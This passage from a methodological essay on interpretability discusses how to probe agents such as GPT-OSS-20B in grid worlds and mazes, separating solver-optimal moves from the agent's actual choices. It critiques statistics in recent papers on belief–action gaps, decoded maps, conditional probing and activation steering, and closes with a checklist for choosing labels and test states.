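An agent's value estimates may have little to do with its moves. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had no discernible effect on the agent's value estimates at any stage of a level. In the test with the passable wall, the agent did not stop where these estimates were highest. This can happen because the value output helps to train the policy but is not used to choose moves.

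Even accurate values for states may rank actions badly. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose value output, after further training, correlated with actual returns at 0.68 to 0.80. But when the model ranked the candidate actions at a single decision, the correlation between its ranking and their outcomes was between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, if the states in a maze have values from −40 to −1 and two actions at a junction differ by 2, an error of 3 hardly affects a comparison across the maze but can reverse the order of the two actions.

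Some "value" labels come from a solver. *Represented but Not Used* tests language models in 5×5 grids where they see only the neighbouring cells. Its labels are shortest distances on the part of the map seen so far, with unseen cells treated as open. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. This shows that the probe can recover the solver's ranking when the agent makes a mistake, but not that the agent ranks its moves that way.

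Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. An edit based on how the activations change when a cell goes from free to blocked worked better. It raised success on 100 test maps from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. Information related to value can therefore affect the models' moves.

### What is optimal given the agent's beliefs

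A bad move in the real maze may be a good move on the agent's mistaken map. To measure this, Okcu and colleagues define the belief–action gap,

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)].

Here a is the action taken, g(s, a) is the value of the state it leads to, and E is the average over the states the agent might be in, according to a probe.

Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 30% chance that it is in cell Y. RIGHT is worth −2 in X and −6 in Y, while UP is worth −4 in X and −3 in Y. On average, RIGHT is worth −3.2 and UP −3.7. If the agent is really in Y and goes RIGHT, a solver marks the move wrong, but the belief–action gap is zero. Going UP would be correct in the maze, with a gap of 0.5.

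In GPT-OSS-20B, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Okcu and colleagues interpret this as better agreement between beliefs and actions. But the decoded beliefs also became less certain, which can shrink the gap by itself. If the probabilities in the example were 60% and 40%, both actions would be worth −3.6 and the gap would be zero whatever the agent did. Computing the gap for random actions would show how much of the fall comes from the less certain beliefs.

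The researcher also has to decide what the agent wants. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that rewards whatever the agent does. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values g from the agent's own choices, so some of the consistency may come from the fitting. Using the distance to a stated goal avoids this problem if the agent is pursuing that goal.

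### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B's moves with both the real grid and a map decoded from the model's activations. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids had five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, stopping any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

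Their reference policy came from A* and gave tied actions equal probability. The main score accepted any optimal action, so ties did not lower it. They also compared the model's action frequencies with the reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. Ties do affect this measure, so an agent that always goes RIGHT when RIGHT and DOWN are tied has a divergence of 0.31 bits in those states, even though it makes no mistakes.

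The model chose an optimal action 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% in open rooms and 66.6% in mazes without loops. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

### The route with the useless key

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key, although up to half of random moves in an open area would too.

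In another test, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. Both routes are optimal, so solver labels can't show whether the model prefers one. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that it is biased towards the route with the key.

As a control, they ran the same grids without the key, but they do not report how often the model then took the same route. If that rate was 65%, the key made almost no difference, but if it was 40%, the key added 27 percentage points. We can't safely assume it was 50%, because the model may prefer certain directions. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, before any reasoning, the model gave RIGHT an average probability of 66% when it eventually went RIGHT. The corresponding figure was only 14% for both UP and DOWN.

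The other reported comparisons don't settle the question. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each kind. Paired runs with and without the key shared an average of 65.6% of the cells that either visited, but the model samples its moves, so two runs without a key would differ too. If it independently chose one particular route 67.3% of the time in both conditions, only 56% of the pairs would match.

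The bias is plausible, but the reported control does not establish it. Counting how many no-key runs passed through the key's cell would give the missing baseline. Moving the key to the other route would also test for the bias.

### Moves on the real and decoded maps

Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map with a probe that took the activations from just before the reasoning and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe was 75.7% accurate and a linear one 39.1%. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it.

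The researchers then computed the optimal actions on each decoded map. The first two percentage columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated from other rates they reported.

| Grid | Optimal on real map | Optimal on decoded map | Optimal only on real map | Optimal only on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
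| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were optimal on the real map in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest. Among moves that were optimal on only one map, more were optimal on the real one at every grid size, although the numbers were almost equal on the largest grids. The decoded map therefore leaves out some of the information behind the model's moves.

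They also report a figure for the share of actions that are optimal on both maps, but it can't measure that, because at a wall density of 0.4 it is 93.7%, higher than the accuracy on either map alone.

Walls missing from the decoded map could also explain the moves that fit only that map. A map with few walls is close to an open room, where stepping straight towards the goal is always optimal. If an agent always stepped straight towards the goal and bumped into walls, its moves would fit such a map well, even if it had represented every wall.

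The model may also represent walls that the probe fails to detect. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked it whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, and it was always right. Their probes on the original activations were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction and on whether the activations came from before or after reasoning. In three cases where the model had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that there was a wall in that direction. These cases show that a bad move need not come from an inaccurate map, although the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not used when it moved.

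Arghal and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty by considering 3, 5 or 10 likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then counted as optimal than on the real map. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans over several possible states. But considering more positions makes more actions acceptable. If the goal could be on either side of the agent, for example, both LEFT and RIGHT count as optimal. Scoring random moves the same way would show how much of the increase comes from the looser criterion.

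### Plans and patching

Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves, using the moves it later made as labels. Their best decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, and 41.5% from activations before it. Activations from before reasoning were better for predicting longer sequences, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

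Random guessing is too weak a baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose the model repeats its previous direction on 70% of steps. A decoder that read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and repeated it would get all of the first five moves right about 10% of the time. The actual decoder predicted all ten moves at once so that it could not build later moves on earlier ones, but it could still give the same answer for every step. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but weak evidence of a longer plan.

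For activation patching, the researchers used pairs of 7×7 grids that shared no optimal action, and kept only pairs where the model moved optimally in both. None of 456 patches to a single layer changed the model's move. Patching all layers at once could change it, but patching all layers for the text of the grid is close to giving the model the other grid. The experiments therefore do not show that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

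### States where solver and agent disagree

Suppose a solver and an agent choose the same action in 800 of 1,000 test states. A researcher trains a readout on other states where the two agree, so that the training labels favour neither, and gets these results:

| Test states | Readout matches the agent | Readout matches the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 800 where they agree | 95% | 95% |
| 200 where they disagree | 80% | 12% |
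| All 1,000 | 92% | 78.4% |

A researcher who looked only at the solver's pooled score might report that the activations contain the optimal move nearly four times out of five. But 760 of the 784 matches come from states where the agent makes the same move as the solver. In the 200 states where the two moves differ, the readout matches the agent 160 times and the solver 24 times, so it is decoding the agent's choice or something closely related to it.

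The probe may have learned only the easier signal, as with the heuristic in the 1,000 mazes, so the solver's move could still be in the activations. The researcher should also train separate probes on the two sets of labels. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer, both with more than 90% accuracy. Since the two digits differed in half of the cases, each probe must have been right in at least about 80% of those cases. The activations therefore contained information about both answers.

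The second probe might have done the addition itself. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum reliably only in much later layers. This suggests the network had done much of the addition, although later layers might also store the inputs in a form that makes addition easier for a probe.

### Conditional probing

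Conditional probing tests whether the activations add anything to what a researcher can already predict. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations h, and another on the baseline alone:

gain = score(B, h) − score(B).

Subtracting the scores of two separate probes can give the wrong answer. Suppose the activations contain the agent's choice in the 200 disagreement states and are blank in the other 800. A probe on the activations alone would be right in about 40% of states, because it would have to guess among four moves in the blank ones. The solver's move alone predicts the agent's in 80% of states, so the activations appear to be 40 points worse. Together, the two predict every move, a gain of 20 points over the solver's move alone.

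In the example with the readout, the solver's move again predicts the agent's choice 80% of the time. Following the readout whenever it differs from the solver raises this to 92%. The agent's move also predicts the solver's 80% of the time, but adding the readout doesn't improve that prediction. The readout therefore adds information about the agent's choice but none about the solver's. The baseline should also include the raw input, because the agent's departures from the solver may be predictable from the map.

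The possible gain depends on the test states. If the solver and agent disagreed in only 50 of the 1,000, the gain could not exceed 5 points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. With a floor of 80% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 92% recovers 60% of the possible improvement. If randomness in the agent's choices lowers the ceiling to 95%, the same score recovers 80%.

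Comparing a probe's accuracy with a suitable floor can overturn a result. In Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate. Garg found a floor of 80% by predicting each square from who had placed its disc and ignoring all later flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the linear probe was 99% accurate and the floor was 81%, so the activations did contain information about the flips.

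### Adding an intervention

Conditional probing still does not show that the agent uses the information. If the readout in the example reflects the agent's plan, changing the activations so that the readout gives the solver's move should make the agent play that move in disagreement states. The researcher should make the edit well before the output, where it cannot simply overwrite the answer, and check that later moves change too.

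An experiment that edits a model's activations needs a random edit of the same size as a control. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer GPT-OSS-20B towards a chosen action and succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all of one layer's activations for the last 12 or so tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning worked in up to 20.8% of cases.

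Editing the text was much more effective. Adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct always made the model switch if it had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 70%. When that probability was at least 95%, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. As in the Sokoban experiments, a failed edit may only mean that the researcher changed the wrong activations.

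### Choosing labels and test states

1. State whether the claim concerns the best move, the agent's next move, its route, its values or its beliefs, and choose the matching label.
2. Give the solver the agent's objective and compute the full optimal action set. Treat the solver and agent as disagreeing only when the agent's action is outside that set. Keep tied states separate, because they can show which good move the agent prefers but not whether it can find one.
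3. Run the agent several times from each state. The variation between runs limits how well any probe can predict its choice.
4. Collect at least 100 disagreement states from different mazes or positions. Include states where a simple heuristic predicts a third action.
5. Choose the layer and the moment for the probe using other states. To study how the agent makes its choice, read the activations before that choice has settled.
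6. Train probes on the solver's and the agent's labels separately, and report their scores for agreement and disagreement states. Give the baseline probe the raw input and the competing label.
7. Choose an edit, predict which move it should produce, and test it on new disagreement states alongside a random edit of the same size.
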